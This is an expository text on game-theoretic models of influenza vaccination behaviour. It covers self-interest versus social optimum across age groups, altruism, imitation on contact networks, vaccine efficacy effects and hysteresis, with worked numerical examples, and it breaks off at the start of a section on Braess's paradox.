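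## Young and old in influenza: when those who spread it gain least from the vaccine

Most of the games so far assume that everyone spreads influenza equally and suffers equally from it. In an ordinary winter, children spread it most, while the elderly are most likely to die from it. The people whose vaccination would help others most therefore gain least from being vaccinated. Galvani, Reluga and Chapman (2007), in *Long-standing influenza vaccination policy is in accord with individual self-interest*, built a vaccination game around this mismatch.

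### Whom self-interest vaccinates

Galvani and colleagues based the costs in their game on a questionnaire about how people see influenza and the vaccine. The relative cost c is much lower for someone who fears dying of influenza than for someone who expects a few days in bed. The respondents knew at least that symptoms last four to five days, according to HealthEngine's *To contain flu epidemic vaccinate children not the elderly*, a news report on the research.

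In the game's Nash equilibrium for seasonal influenza, people follow their self-interest, which favours vaccinating the elderly because they have the most to lose. The social optimum favours vaccinating the young, because that cuts transmission to everyone. Galvani told HealthEngine that vaccinating most young people would virtually eliminate influenza. The CDC had long given priority to the elderly, so its advice matched what self-interested people would do.

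### Why total coverage can mislead

An invented town of 100 people, 80 of them younger and 20 elderly, shows how far apart the two patterns can be. If nobody were immune, a younger person with influenza would infect two other younger people. Elderly people infect nobody and are exposed to the virus half as often as younger people, but influenza is ten times as bad for them as for younger people. The vaccine is perfect, and getting vaccinated is a fifth as bad as influenza is for a younger person.

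Younger people then face the one-season game described earlier, with R0 = 2 and c = 0.2. About 35 of the 80 get vaccinated, and the others each have a 20% chance of infection. An elderly person's chance is about 11%, but the illness is so much worse for them that all 20 get vaccinated. The table compares this outcome with two others.

| Who is vaccinated | Total coverage | Infections per 100 people |
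|---|---|---|
| 35 younger, 20 elderly (self-interest) | 55% | 9 |
| 40 younger, no elderly (social optimum) | 40% | 0 |
| 20 younger, 20 elderly | 40% | 35 |

When people act in their own interest, the town has 15 more vaccinations than at the optimum but still has an epidemic. The last two rows have the same total coverage, but one has no epidemic and in the other a third of the town gets influenza, so a health ministry that reported only total coverage would miss the difference.

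The vaccine may also work less well in old age. If it protected only half of the elderly, all 20 would still want it out of self-interest, and about one of them would catch influenza. That case would do more harm than the nine cases among younger people combined.

A health agency that doubts it can persuade enough younger people to get vaccinated still has good reason to vaccinate the elderly. The optimum leaves the elderly out only because it assumes that 40 younger people get vaccinated, which is enough to stop the epidemic. If only 35 did and none of the elderly were vaccinated, about two elderly people would catch influenza, which is as bad as 20 younger people catching it. The burden of vaccinating all 20 elderly people is equivalent to that of only four infections among younger people.

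### Pandemics bring the two closer, if the vaccine is early

Some pandemics are unusually severe for the young, which gives them personal reasons to want the vaccine. Galvani writes that in a pandemic "individual and community incentives are in greater accord." HealthEngine goes further, reporting that the two strategies give the same result.

*Optimal H1N1 vaccination strategies based on self-interest versus group interest*, which later modelled the 2009 pandemic, finds that uptake under self-interest is close to the optimum. If the vaccine arrives three weeks before the peak, self-interest leads 76% of people to take it, compared with 82% under the optimal plan. That plan vaccinates 93% of people under 24, 96% of adults up to 64, and 1% of those aged 65 or over. Per 100,000 people, it averts 25,767 clinical infections, 182 hospitalisations and 9 deaths.

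Self-interested and optimal coverage no longer agree when the vaccine is late. If vaccination starts three weeks after the peak, self-interested coverage is only 37%, while the optimum is still 73%. By then, vaccination offers each person little benefit but can still prevent infections in others. Under the optimal plan, starting at the peak averts 15,683 infections per 100,000 people, about 10,000 fewer than starting three weeks before it.

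### Paying people for the group's result

Galvani and colleagues looked for ways to align self-interest with the optimum. In *Using game theory to examine incentives in influenza vaccination behavior* (2012), Chapman and colleagues tried a direct one in the laboratory, paying people according to how well their whole group did.

The players were 287 undergraduates. According to Rutgers University, where Chapman worked, each was labelled "young" or "old" and started with 4,000 points, exchangeable for money later. Vaccination and infection both cost points. The Association for Psychological Science's *Flu psychology* adds that vaccination cost young players more than old players, while infection cost old players more. The vaccine was 80% effective for the young and 50% effective for the old. Players repeatedly decided in private whether to get vaccinated. After each decision, an epidemic model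 determined who fell ill, with the young spreading more influenza than the old.

In the half of the groups paid by individual score, more elderly than young players got vaccinated, as the Nash equilibrium predicts. In the other half, paid by the group's total, more young than elderly players did, and the groups earned more points overall. Chapman told Rutgers University that the results were "a lot less extreme than the theoretical model," in which the optimum has every young player vaccinating and no elderly player doing so.

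The young players under group pay, whom Chapman described as vaccinating "altruistically", may have acted out of self-interest, because each player's own money depended on the group's total. The experiment shows that people can reach something close to the social optimum when they earn more by doing so. This result is notable because it required elderly players to hold back from a vaccine that seemed intended for them.

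The players paid by individual score are better evidence about altruism, and their results are discouraging. Among them, the young vaccinated less than the elderly, even though, according to the Association for Psychological Science, all the volunteers received detailed instructions on herd immunity before they played. This counts against the Association's suggestion that young people may vaccinate for others' benefit once they understand herd immunity. A later experiment, *Free-Riding Behavior in Vaccination Decisions*, also found that fewer young players vaccinated (47%, against 62% of elderly players). People may care more about others outside the laboratory, though, where the harm could be a grandmother in hospital rather than points lost by a fellow student.

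### How much people care about infecting others

Shim and colleagues (2012) tried to measure that concern in the case of influenza. As the student magazine Yale Scientific reports, they asked 427 university employees how worried they would be about catching influenza, and about passing it on, with and without the vaccine. The researchers used the first worry to represent self-interest and the second to represent altruism in a game whose players weigh both, and concluded that vaccination decisions were 75% self-interested and 25% altruistic. Such altruism moves predicted coverage from the Nash equilibrium towards the optimum.

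How far coverage moves depends on which infections people count. In the one-season game with identical people, R0 = 2 and c = 0.2, self-interest leads to 44% coverage, and the threshold is 50%. Suppose everyone counts an infection in somebody else as some fraction of one of their own. They might count only the people they would infect directly, or everyone further down the chain as well.

| Infections in others that people count | Weight relative to their own | Coverage | Share infected |
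|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% | 11% |
| Those they would cause directly | 25% | 45% | 9% |
| Those they would cause directly | 100% | 47% | 5% |
| The whole chain | 5% | 47% | 6% |
| The whole chain | 10% or more | 50% | 0% |

A weight of 10% on the whole chain of infections is enough to prevent the epidemic. Just below the threshold, as explained earlier, one more vaccination prevents nearly two infections in others. A tenth of that is about 0.2, which equals c, how bad the vaccine is relative to influenza. The weight needed is about half of c, so the 25% that Shim and colleagues found would be enough for any vaccine up to half as bad as influenza.

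Concern for direct contacts raises coverage much less than concern for everyone. Near the threshold, a person is unlikely to give influenza to anyone they know, and most of the harm from a missed vaccination falls on strangers further down the chain of transmission. Caring about contacts as much as oneself raises coverage no more than giving everybody a 5% weight.

Employees who say they worry about spreading influenza are probably thinking of their children and nearby colleagues. If so, the table's second row is closer than its last row to what Shim and colleagues measured. Their result also relies on what people said they worried about, and those who have already decided to get vaccinated may mention others because it sounds better.

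People can get vaccinated for the sake of others only if they know that others benefit. *Prosocial polio vaccination in Israel* uses a telephone survey of 1,015 parents about a 2013 vaccination campaign, held during an outbreak in which the infections caused no symptoms. It fits several games to the data, and the best-fitting one assumes that only some parents understood that the campaign was meant to benefit others.

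Research on social distancing also finds that slight altruism can matter a great deal. Staying at home does nothing for the health of someone who is already infected, so only concern for others can give them a reason to do it. In *The theory of epidemics with altruism*, Lynch, Schnyder and colleagues (2026) found that staying at home can be rational even for an infected person who values their own life as highly as 100,000 others. In *Reply to Sun*, Schnyder, Lynch and colleagues (2026) add that above a critical level of altruism, the same degree of concern could lead to either of two equilibria, one with far less disease than the other.

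Measured altruism had less effect in a model of Germany's first wave of Covid-19. *The social cost of contacts* (2021) used a survey to estimate the weight people place on others at 8% to 12%, depending on age and sex. In its model, selfish young men would cut their contacts to 40% of normal and altruistic ones to 29%, while the optimum was below 3%. Altruism therefore closed about 30% of the gap. In the vaccination table, a 10% weight on the whole chain of infections closes the entire gap between selfish and optimal vaccination. A measured level of altruism is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which action it is supposed to change and whose infections people count.

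### When only some people are altruistic

The table also assumes that everyone cares about others to the same degree. Suppose instead that 20% of people get vaccinated out of concern for others, whatever their own risk, and the rest are self-interested. Coverage is still 44%, because self-interested people get vaccinated only until their risk falls to 20%, regardless of whose vaccinations lowered it. Each altruist therefore replaces a self-interested person who would otherwise have been vaccinated. Altruists prevent infections only if they make up more than 44% of the population.

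The cancellation is complete in that game because everyone suffers equally from influenza. Amann and Alyousuf (2026), in *Who Vaccinates When Others Matter?*, study a population in which people differ, and the cancellation there is only partial.

In their model, the severity of infection, θ, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the population. An unvaccinated person's risk of infection is proportional to π, the share of people who are unvaccinated. (Coverage is 1 − π.) The vaccine is perfect. Its cost enters through k, which is the cost of vaccination divided by the loss that the most vulnerable person would expect if nobody were vaccinated. A self-interested person gets vaccinated if

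πθ ≥ k.

If everyone is self-interested, the people with the lowest θ stay unvaccinated. Because θ is spread evenly, the person on the borderline has θ equal to the unvaccinated share, π. For that person π × π = k, so π = √k. With k = 0.24, 49% of people stay unvaccinated.

The planner minimises the total cost of infections and vaccinations. If the least vulnerable share π goes unvaccinated, each of them has a risk proportional to π and their average severity is π/2. The total cost per person is therefore

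π³/2 + k(1 − π).

This is lowest when 3π²/2 = k, so the best unvaccinated share is √(2k/3), or 40% for k = 0.24. The gap of 9 points arises, as usual, because self-interested people ignore the infections they could pass on.

Altruists in this model behave as if their own severity were higher by an amount a, which is the number of their regular contacts, times the contacts' average vulnerability, times the weight the altruist gives to other people's losses. Someone with eight contacts of average vulnerability 0.5, who counts their losses at a tenth of their own, has a = 8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. If A is the share of altruists multiplied by a, the unvaccinated share becomes

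π = (√(A² + 4k) − A)/2.

Suppose half the population are altruists with a = 0.4, so that A = 0.2. The formula gives 40% unvaccinated, exactly the planner's figure, but this average combines 20% of altruists with 60% of the self-interested. Without any altruists, 49% of the self-interested would have been unvaccinated. The altruists lower the risk of infection, so some self-interested people who would have taken the vaccine now go without it. Amann and Alyousuf call this free-riding on others' protective behaviour. In this example, free-riding cancels more than half of the coverage that the altruists' concern would have added if the risk had stayed the same.

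It also changes who is protected. Everyone in this model spreads the disease equally, so the planner wants the most vulnerable 60% vaccinated. With half the population altruistic, some self-interested people with a severity of 0.5 go without, while altruists with a severity of 0.3 take the vaccine. Putting the numbers into Amann and Alyousuf's cost formula gives:

| Population (k = 0.24) | Unvaccinated | Total cost per 100 people |
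|---|---|---|
| Everyone self-interested | 49% | 18.1 |
| Half altruistic, a = 0.4 | 40% | 18.4 |
| Everyone altruistic, a = 0.4 | 33% | 17.9 |
| Everyone altruistic, a = 0.2 | 40% | 17.6 |

The half-altruistic population has ideal coverage but the highest costs in the table. The differences are small, but they contradict Amann and Alyousuf's own account that welfare rises as altruists become more common until coverage passes the optimum. Their account holds when each altruist's concern is mild. When a is greater than half of √k, about 0.245 here, even the first altruists raise total costs, because the mismatch between who is vulnerable and who gets vaccinated outweighs the gain in coverage. Mild concern in everyone works better than strong concern in half the population.

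This model assumes that everyone contributes equally to transmission, but the young spread more seasonal influenza than the elderly. In the town of 100, an elderly person who got vaccinated would protect no one else. If the elderly were unvaccinated and coverage was just below the threshold, a younger person who got vaccinated could prevent two infections among the young and perhaps half an infection among the elderly. Because influenza is so much worse for the elderly, a younger person would need to give others' losses a weight of only about 3% to find the vaccine worthwhile.

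### How altruists can vaccinate too much

If everyone is an altruist with a = 0.4, only 33% are unvaccinated and coverage is higher than the planner would choose. Amann and Alyousuf show that coverage exceeds the planner's choice whenever a is greater than √(k/6), which is 0.2 for k = 0.24.

Altruism can push vaccination past the optimum in this model because altruists count all their contacts in the same way, however many of them are already vaccinated. At the optimum, one more vaccination reduces other people's expected losses by π²/2, or 0.08. An altruist with a = 0.2 values this benefit at πa = 0.4 × 0.2, which is also 0.08, but an altruist with a = 0.4 values it at 0.16, twice its true size. People who knew the true effect of their vaccination, and gave other people's losses the same weight as their own, would stop vaccinating at the optimum.

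The planner also ignores any satisfaction that altruists get from protecting others. Amann and Alyousuf acknowledge that if this satisfaction were included as a benefit, it could outweigh the cost of the additional vaccinations, which might then no longer count as "over-vaccination."

### Subsidies, appeals and pressure

In a self-interested population, a subsidy worth a third of the vaccine's cost would bring coverage to the optimum. With k = 0.24, the subsidy lowers people's cost to 0.16, and the square root of 0.16 is 0.4. The subsidy needed shrinks as the population becomes more altruistic, reaching zero at A = 0.2.

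Appeals to altruism are meant to raise A instead. In *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives* (2016), for example, Li, Taylor and colleagues told people about potential influenza victims who would suffer because others had decided not to vaccinate. Amann and Alyousuf cite this study among the experiments in which messages about protecting others raised vaccination or the intention to vaccinate.

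They also warn that such appeals weaken the effect of subsidies, because people who already vaccinate for others' sake do not need the money. They are right that the effect is weakened, but in the example the change is tiny. Raising A from 0 to 0.2 makes a small subsidy about 2% less effective, which is hardly a reason to choose between appeals and subsidies.

Pressure on the unvaccinated, such as keeping them out of restaurants or workplaces, can produce the same coverage as a subsidy but leave the population much worse off. Suppose people are self-interested and the pressure takes 0.08 from each unvaccinated person, the same amount the subsidy gave each vaccinated person. Coverage again rises to 60%. But the subsidy only moves money from taxpayers to the vaccinated, while the loss from being shut out benefits nobody. Total losses are 20.8 per 100 people under pressure, compared with 17.6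 under the subsidy and 18.1 with neither policy.

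## Copying neighbours: influenza vaccination on contact networks

In the games so far, people decide by estimating their risk, remembering past winters or considering others. They might instead go by what happened to a friend. If a friend skipped the influenza vaccine last year and stayed well, skipping it looks sensible, even if the friend was lucky. *Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks* (Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2011) presents a game in which people learn this way.

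### Choosing, then copying

In each season, people first choose whether to get vaccinated, and then an epidemic runs until nobody is infectious. Afterwards, each person picks one of their contacts at random, compares outcomes with them, and may copy their choice.

Fu, Zhuo and Chen (2025), in *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs*, write out the payoffs. If catching influenza counts as a loss of 1, a vaccinated person who stays healthy has a payoff of −c, and one who catches influenza anyway has −c − 1. An unvaccinated person has 0 if they stay healthy and −1 if they don't. The chance of copying the neighbour is

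1/(1 + exp(−κ × payoff difference)),

where the difference is the neighbour's payoff minus one's own, and κ is how strongly people respond to payoffs. At κ = 0 people copy half the time, whatever happened. At a very high κ they always copy someone who did better and never copy someone who did worse.

Suppose c = 0.2. Anna got vaccinated and stayed healthy, so her payoff is −0.2. Her neighbour Ben did not get vaccinated and also stayed healthy, so his payoff is 0. Because Ben's payoff is 0.2 higher, Anna copies him with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or 55%, if κ = 1, and 88% if κ = 10. If Ben had caught influenza, his payoff would have been 0.8 lower than Anna's, and the probability would have been 31% for κ = 1 and 0.03% for κ = 10.

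Anna goes by what happened to Ben rather than by his risk of infection. She sees only that he stayed healthy, even if half of all unvaccinated people caught influenza that winter.

### Why paying attention to results can lower coverage

In 2011, Fu and colleagues found that as people become better at copying successful choices, coverage falls below the level that self-interested calculation would produce. The equation in the 2025 paper shows why. Take a perfect vaccine and a mixed population, in which anyone can meet anyone, and let w again be an unvaccinated person's risk. Coverage stops changing when

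w × tanh(κ(1 − c)/2) = (1 − w) × tanh(κc/2).

Tanh (the hyperbolic tangent) is close to its input when the input is small, and levels off at 1 when the input is large. The left side is the pull towards the vaccine when vaccinated people are compared with unvaccinated people who fell ill, and the right side is the pull away from it when they are compared with unvaccinated people who stayed well.

If κ is small, the equation reduces to w = c, which is the Nash equilibrium. If κ is very large, both tanh terms equal 1 and w = 1/2. People then notice who did better but not by how much, so avoiding a sore arm counts for as much as avoiding a week in bed. Coverage settles where half of the unvaccinated catch influenza, whatever the cost of the vaccine. With R0 = 2, the equation and the final-size relation give:

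| Relative cost (c) | Coverage, small κ | Epidemic size, small κ | Coverage, κ = 10 | Epidemic size, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 5% | 40% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 11% | 35% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| 0.7 | 14% | 60% | 29% | 37% |

Responding strongly to payoffs lowers coverage only when the vaccine is less than half as bad as influenza, as most people presumably think it is. Infection Control Today wrote of the 2011 research that the spread of vaccine avoidance can turn a minor outbreak into an epidemic four times as large. The top row of the table shows an increase of about that size.

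The effect depends heavily on κ, and modellers choose very different values for it. *Imperfect Vaccine Aggravates the Long-Standing Dilemma of Voluntary Vaccination* (Wu, Fu and Wang, 2011) sets it close to zero, because earlier research suggested that people respond weakly when they imitate. The 2025 model uses κ = 1, at which coverage for c = 0.2 is still 44%. *Interplay between cost and effectiveness in influenza vaccine uptake* (Arefin, Masaki and colleagues, 2019) describes a value equivalent to κ = 10 as typical.

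Coverage also depends on how many people Anna asks. In the model by Arefin and colleagues, people compare their own result with the average result of everyone who chose differently. With c = 0.2 and κ = 10, that rule gives 42% coverage instead of 35%, because people no longer judge the choice to go unvaccinated by one neighbour who happened to avoid infection.

### Grids and networks

In a mixed population, coverage falls gradually as the vaccine's cost rises. Fu and colleagues also put people on lattices, grids where everyone has a few fixed neighbours, and on networks where some people have many more contacts than others. In both, people catch infection from, and imitate, only their neighbours. Coverage was high when the cost was low, but fell sharply once the cost exceeded a critical value.

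According to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccine vacuum* (2010), the researchers concluded that self-interested people can defeat an epidemic, but that their success is sensitive to small changes in how they see the vaccine's price, the time it takes, its inconvenience or its side effects.

One likely reason for the sudden drop is that protection is local. On a grid, only a few neighbours protect a person who refuses the vaccine. If those neighbours copy the refusal, that protection disappears, some of them fall ill, and others nearby see this. This could keep refusal rare while the cost of vaccination is low. At a higher cost, groups of people who refuse the vaccine persist, and once these groups connect, the virus can spread through the whole population.

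Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, show how to find the equilibrium on any network. They start from Bauch and Earn's model of a disease that circulates constantly and calculate each person's risk from the list of who is in contact with whom. They search for the coverage at which the average risk to an unvaccinated person equals c. They apply the method to seven real networks, including a village in Malawi, a primary school on two different days, a conference and several sets of Facebook links.

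In the village, where people had about eight contacts on average, coverage was higher than in a comparable mixed population when the cost of vaccination, c, was below about 0.39, and lower when it was above that. Nobody took the vaccine once c reached 0.59, compared with 0.64 in the mixed population. The Facebook networks, where the number of contacts varies far more, showed the same pattern more strongly.

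Variation in the number of contacts raises vaccination coverage when the cost of vaccination, c, is low and reduces it when c is high. At low cost, a few very well-connected people keep the disease spreading at a coverage that would nearly eliminate it in a well-mixed population, so others still have reason to vaccinate. At high cost, the many people with few contacts hold down the average risk, so it falls below c at lower coverage. Tjikundi and Broom note that the 2011 simulations also showed more vaccination at low cost on networks with very uneven contacts.

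Some vaccination persisted in the primary school until c reached about 0.93, more because of the number of contacts than the school's structure. The pupils had almost 50 contacts each, and every contact carries the same chance of infection in this model, so R0 is about 17 in the mixed version of the school, compared with about 2.7 in the village.

These networks never change, a common simplification, as Wei, Lin and Wu (2019) point out in *Vaccination dilemma on an evolving social network*. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Epidemic Dynamics of Mutant Strains with Evolutionary Game-based Vaccination Behavior*, keep the network fixed but let the virus mutate and let people decide during the epidemic. Uptake was most sensitive to the vaccine's cost, its efficacy and the perceived risk of side effects. They report that vaccination contained outbreaks in a range of scenarios. Their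 assumption that people become keener on the vaccine as more of the population takes it makes this result less surprising, because it works directly against free-riding.

### When well-connected people decide from last season

Tjikundi and Broom assume that everyone has the same chance of vaccinating, because people know the average risk but not their own. In Cornforth and colleagues' model, by contrast, players know exactly how many contacts they have and how likely a random contact was to catch influenza last season. They use both to estimate their own risk, and get vaccinated if the benefit exceeds the cost. As a result, players get vaccinated if and only if they have more than a certain number of contacts.

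On a network simulated from data on a city's households, schools and workplaces, people vaccinate at equilibrium if they have more than about 26 contacts, and 6.8% of the population does. On a network where most people have few contacts and a handful have a great many, the cut-off is about 109 contacts. Only 0.066% of the population gets vaccinated, but the risk of infection is lower than in the city because those few people would otherwise have caused much of the spread. Coverage alone is therefore a poor guide to protection when the most connected people vaccinate first. However, 6.8% is a small fraction of real adult coverage in the United States, and the model gives older people no extra reason to vaccinate.

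The population may never reach the equilibrium, as the earlier swings show. If there was no influenza last season, everyone estimates their risk as zero and nobody gets vaccinated. The virus then spreads freely, and the following year everyone except those with the fewest contacts wants the vaccine. Most adults and schoolchildren in the simulated city have similar numbers of contacts, around 20, so a modest change in perceived risk moves a large part of the population across the cut-off at once.

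In networks where some people have far more contacts than others, people change their vaccination decisions at different times, and the swings in uptake are milder when the virus spreads weakly. But the swings persist at transmission rates high enough to end them in the city network. If people remember only one season, uptake can only settle at a steady level or alternate between two levels.

Cornforth and colleagues leave out immunity carried over from one winter to the next, which could either reduce these swings or produce similar ones. People who know that last year's infection still protects them have no reason to get vaccinated, so coverage would swing less. But epidemics could also alternate between large and small without any change in behaviour. With R0 = 2 and no vaccine, an epidemic infects 80% of the population. If half of those people are still immune a year later, the next epidemic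 infects only about 19%. A severe winter followed by a mild one is therefore not evidence that people overreacted to the severe one.

A virus that spreads more easily can infect fewer people in the simulated city, because the additional vaccinations more than make up for the faster spread. Steinegger, Cardillo and colleagues (2018), in *Interplay between cost and benefits triggers nontrivial vaccination uptake*, prove a similar result for a mixed population. In their model, people judge their risk from last season's infection rate and how infectious the virus is. As the virus becomes more infectious, just enough additional people get vaccinated that each early case still infects the same number of people. This leaves fewer people to infect, so the epidemic is smaller.

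This holds only for a fixed level of infection in the previous season. Steinegger and colleagues warn that a very infectious disease under good control may be dangerous later, because a season with few infections leads people to underestimate it.

### Why a better vaccine can lower coverage

A vaccine that works better gives each person more reason to take it, but it also makes other people's vaccinations more useful to the unvaccinated. Wu and colleagues separate the two effects. Their vaccine fully protects a share ε of those who take it and does nothing for the rest, so at coverage p the protected share of the population is εp. Getting vaccinated lowers a person's own risk by εw. With weak responsiveness, coverage therefore settles where εw = c, or

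w = c/ε.

As ε rises, the risk to unprotected people at this equilibrium falls, and it can fall only if more people are protected. The protected share therefore always increases. Wu and colleagues show that this is true for any disease whose risk falls as protection spreads. The number vaccinated is the protected share divided by ε, and it can go either way. For one influenza season with R0 = 2 and c = 0.2, the final-size relation gives:

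| Vaccine efficacy (ε) | Vaccinated | Protected | Infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 30% | 59% | 18% | 55% |
| 40% | 77% | 31% | 35% |
| 60% | 65% | 39% | 20% |
| 80% | 53% | 42% | 14% |
| 100% | 44% | 44% | 11% |

If a health ministry replaced a 40% effective vaccine with an 80% effective one, coverage would fall from 77% to 53%. The ministry might conclude that its campaign had failed, even though infections had fallen by more than half.

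Wu and colleagues use the lifetime risk from a circulating disease instead of the risk in a single season. They find that if the disease is infectious enough, everyone may choose to be vaccinated at intermediate vaccine efficacies. With R0 = 10 and c = 0.1, this happens at efficacies between about 11% and 89%. Coverage then falls to 89% as efficacy approaches 100%.

In Steinegger and colleagues' model, making the vaccine less effective raises coverage if more than half the population is protected. Coverage is (1/ε)(1 − a/ε), where ε is the vaccine's effectiveness and a is its cost divided by the loss a person expects from being unprotected when nobody else is protected. If a = 0.3, a perfect vaccine reaches 70% of people, while a 60% effective one reaches 83% and protects exactly half the population. The one-half threshold comes from the assumption that risk falls linearly as more people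 are protected, until everyone is. In the table above, coverage peaks with 31% protected.

Arefin and colleagues find the same peak when people can choose between two influenza vaccines. A trivalent vaccine covers two strains of influenza A and one of influenza B, and a quadrivalent one adds a second B strain. In the model, they work equally well against A, but the quadrivalent one works better against B. If both cost the same, those who vaccinate choose the quadrivalent vaccine. Nobody takes it when its efficacy is low. As its efficacy rises, coverage increases until nearly everyone is vaccinated, then declines.

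If the quadrivalent vaccine costs more, people tend to choose the cheaper one as long as it is at least about 40% effective against influenza B, and influenza B keeps spreading. For example, everybody takes the cheaper vaccine when the relative costs are 0.6 for the quadrivalent vaccine and 0.4 for the cheaper one, and their efficacies against B are 60% and 40%. When the efficacies rise to 80% and 60%, some people stop getting vaccinated, though the population as a whole is better off.

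In the first case, everyone is vaccinated even though each person would do better on average by declining. By the model's equations, a person who declined would have about a 58% chance of catching influenza, compared with 35% for vaccinated people. The vaccine therefore prevents 0.23 infections per person, at a cost equal to 0.4 infections. People take it because they compare their own result with other people's average. An unvaccinated person who fell ill sees that vaccinated people did better on average, and a vaccinated person who stayed well sees that unvaccinated people did worse. Copying can therefore push coverage too high as well as too low.

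All of this assumes that people know the vaccine's efficacy. Suppose it rises from 50% to 80% but nobody notices. People who still believe it is 50% will get vaccinated only until the risk has fallen to 0.2/0.5 = 40%, as before. This free-riding lowers coverage from 72% to 45%, so the epidemic still infects 26% of the population despite the better vaccine.

In the reverse case, the vaccine is still 50% effective, but people come to believe that it is 80% effective. Coverage rises to 85%, and the epidemic shrinks to 14%. Wu and colleagues suggest using the media to raise the perceived effectiveness of vaccination. That is good advice where people underrate a vaccine, but a campaign that oversold one would depend on people not checking its claims.

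### When coverage does not recover

Coverage shows hysteresis if it depends on past costs as well as the present one. A fall in coverage then isn't undone when the cost returns to its old level. The leaky vaccine described earlier can cause hysteresis because it is worth more when the epidemic is smaller. Fu and colleagues' 2025 paper combines such a vaccine with imitation.

One of their examples has R0 = 2.5, κ = 1 and a vaccine that blocks 40% of transmission at each exposure. If nobody is vaccinated, 89% of the population catches influenza, and a vaccinated person would be exposed so often that their risk would still be 74%. If everyone is vaccinated, each person's risk is 58%, while a person who refused would have a 77% risk. As coverage rises, the reduction in a person's risk from being vaccinated grows from about 15 percentage points to about 18.

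Putting these values into their equation gives two critical costs. Below about 0.15 everyone ends up vaccinated, and above about 0.19 nobody does. In between, people keep doing what they did before. If a clinic closes and the cost c rises from 0.17 to 0.20, coverage collapses. Reopening the clinic brings c back to 0.17, but coverage stays near zero until c falls below 0.15. Recovery also requires a few people to keep getting vaccinated throughout, because otherwise there is nobody left to copy.

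The vaccine in the previous subsection either works fully or not at all. With such a vaccine, each vaccination makes the next one less worthwhile, so nothing keeps coverage stuck at a low level. This is probably why Arefin and colleagues found that the starting level of coverage made no difference. Whether coverage can get stuck may therefore depend on how a vaccine fails as well as how often.

Fu and colleagues ran the same game on a square grid, where coverage switched abruptly between nearly everyone and nobody at costs around 0.015, even with an 80% effective vaccine. They take this as a sign that populations are more fragile when people have few neighbours, but the listed rates suggest another explanation. An infectious person infects a given neighbour at a rate of 0.04 per day and recovers at a rate of 0.1, so the chance of infecting that neighbour before recovering is 0.04/0.14, or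 29%. An infection can spread across a square grid only if that chance is at least 50%. Outbreaks would therefore stay close to the 30 initial cases even if nobody were vaccinated, and people would have little reason to accept even a low-cost vaccine.

They also use the grid to study beliefs. They make 2% of people permanently averse to the vaccine by adding 0.1 to its perceived cost for them. Neutral neighbours copy their refusals, so the cost at which coverage collapses falls by more than half. The averse group is small, but the perceived cost added for its members is several times the cost at which coverage collapses on this grid.

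When people can copy beliefs as well as choices, the damage is much milder, and the averse group never exceeds about 6% of the population. A vaccinated person who dreads the vaccine perceives a lower payoff than one who doesn't, so neighbours are less likely to copy them. Aversion survives almost entirely among unvaccinated people, because it doesn't lower their payoffs.

McWhorter and Fu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis*, found hysteresis even with a perfect vaccine. Their players learn from their own experience instead of copying their neighbours. Each player sees how many of their four neighbours are vaccinated and gradually learns which choice has paid off in that situation. Eventually nearly all of them vaccinate either always or never. When the cost of vaccination rises, coverage stays high for a while, and when the cost falls, coverage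 is slow to recover. This lag occurs only if players rarely experiment, because those who have stopped vaccinating can't discover that the cost has fallen unless they try the vaccine again.

In one set of runs, these players reached 91.3% coverage, which McWhorter and Fu describe as almost exactly the herd immunity threshold of 11/12. That threshold corresponds to R0 = 12, but a person with four neighbours cannot infect twelve people. With the rates in those runs, and if the network is otherwise random, about 62% coverage would be enough. The players seem to vaccinate far more than they need to, perhaps out of the same habit that produces the hysteresis. They also kept vaccinating in runs where R0 was below 1 and the disease could not spread.

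Fu and colleagues cite whooping cough vaccination in England and Wales as a real example. Uptake fell to about 30% in 1978 and did not reach 91% until 1992. The slow recovery fits hysteresis, but the figures would look the same if parents had changed their minds slowly or gone on fearing the vaccine. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what parents thought of the vaccine in each year.

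### When the vaccinated have a different epidemic

People who learn from others' results can also be misled because infection spreads differently among the vaccinated and the unvaccinated. Liu, Sieber and colleagues (2026) study this effect for masks and distancing in *Changes in behaviour when adherers to an intervention experience a different epidemic*. If a mask halves transmission whether the infected or the susceptible person wears it, transmission is a quarter as likely when both wear one. They therefore model infections separately among people who follow the measure and people who don't.

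As with vaccines, most people follow the measure when its effectiveness is intermediate. They can then make up most of the cases, although each of them is less likely to be infected than someone who ignores it. The efficacy table above shows the same pattern. With a 40% effective vaccine, 77% of people are vaccinated and have a 30% risk, while the unvaccinated have a 50% risk. Of every 35 people who catch influenza, 23 are vaccinated, which would make the vaccine look useless if it were reported without the risks for each group.

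Comparing infection rates instead of numbers of cases removes that error, but another remains if people mix mainly with others who made the same choice. The infection rate among the vaccinated is then low partly because their neighbours are vaccinated too, so the vaccine looks more effective than it is. Someone who copies a single neighbour may instead underestimate the vaccine, if that neighbour skipped it and stayed well because everyone else in the house had taken it.

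## When more protection leads to more infection: three models

In the basic SIR model, vaccinating more people before an outbreak either shrinks the epidemic or leaves it at zero. In three other models, each with an added assumption, better protection or higher coverage can leave more people infected. In the first, people can replace the vaccine with a cheaper, less reliable precaution. In the second, people drop their other precautions as coverage rises. In the third, two strains of influenza compete and the vaccine works against only one. The second is the only model in which an outbreak becomes worse than it would be with no vaccination, and it is worse only for a time.

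### A cheaper alternative to the vaccine

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Braess’s Paradox in Epidemic Game*, gave people a third option besides vaccinating and doing nothing. They can protect themselves by, for example, wearing a mask or avoiding crowds. This works with probability δ. If it fails, they are as exposed as someone who did nothing. The payoffs are:

| Choice | Stays healthy | Catches influenza |
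|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −1 |
| Self-protection | −b | −1 − b |
| Vaccination | −c | Cannot happen |

The main runs use b = 0.1 and c = 0.4. In them, 2,500 people live on a square grid with four neighbours each. After every season, each person picks a neighbour at random and may copy the neighbour's choice, following the imitation rule described earlier with κ = 10.

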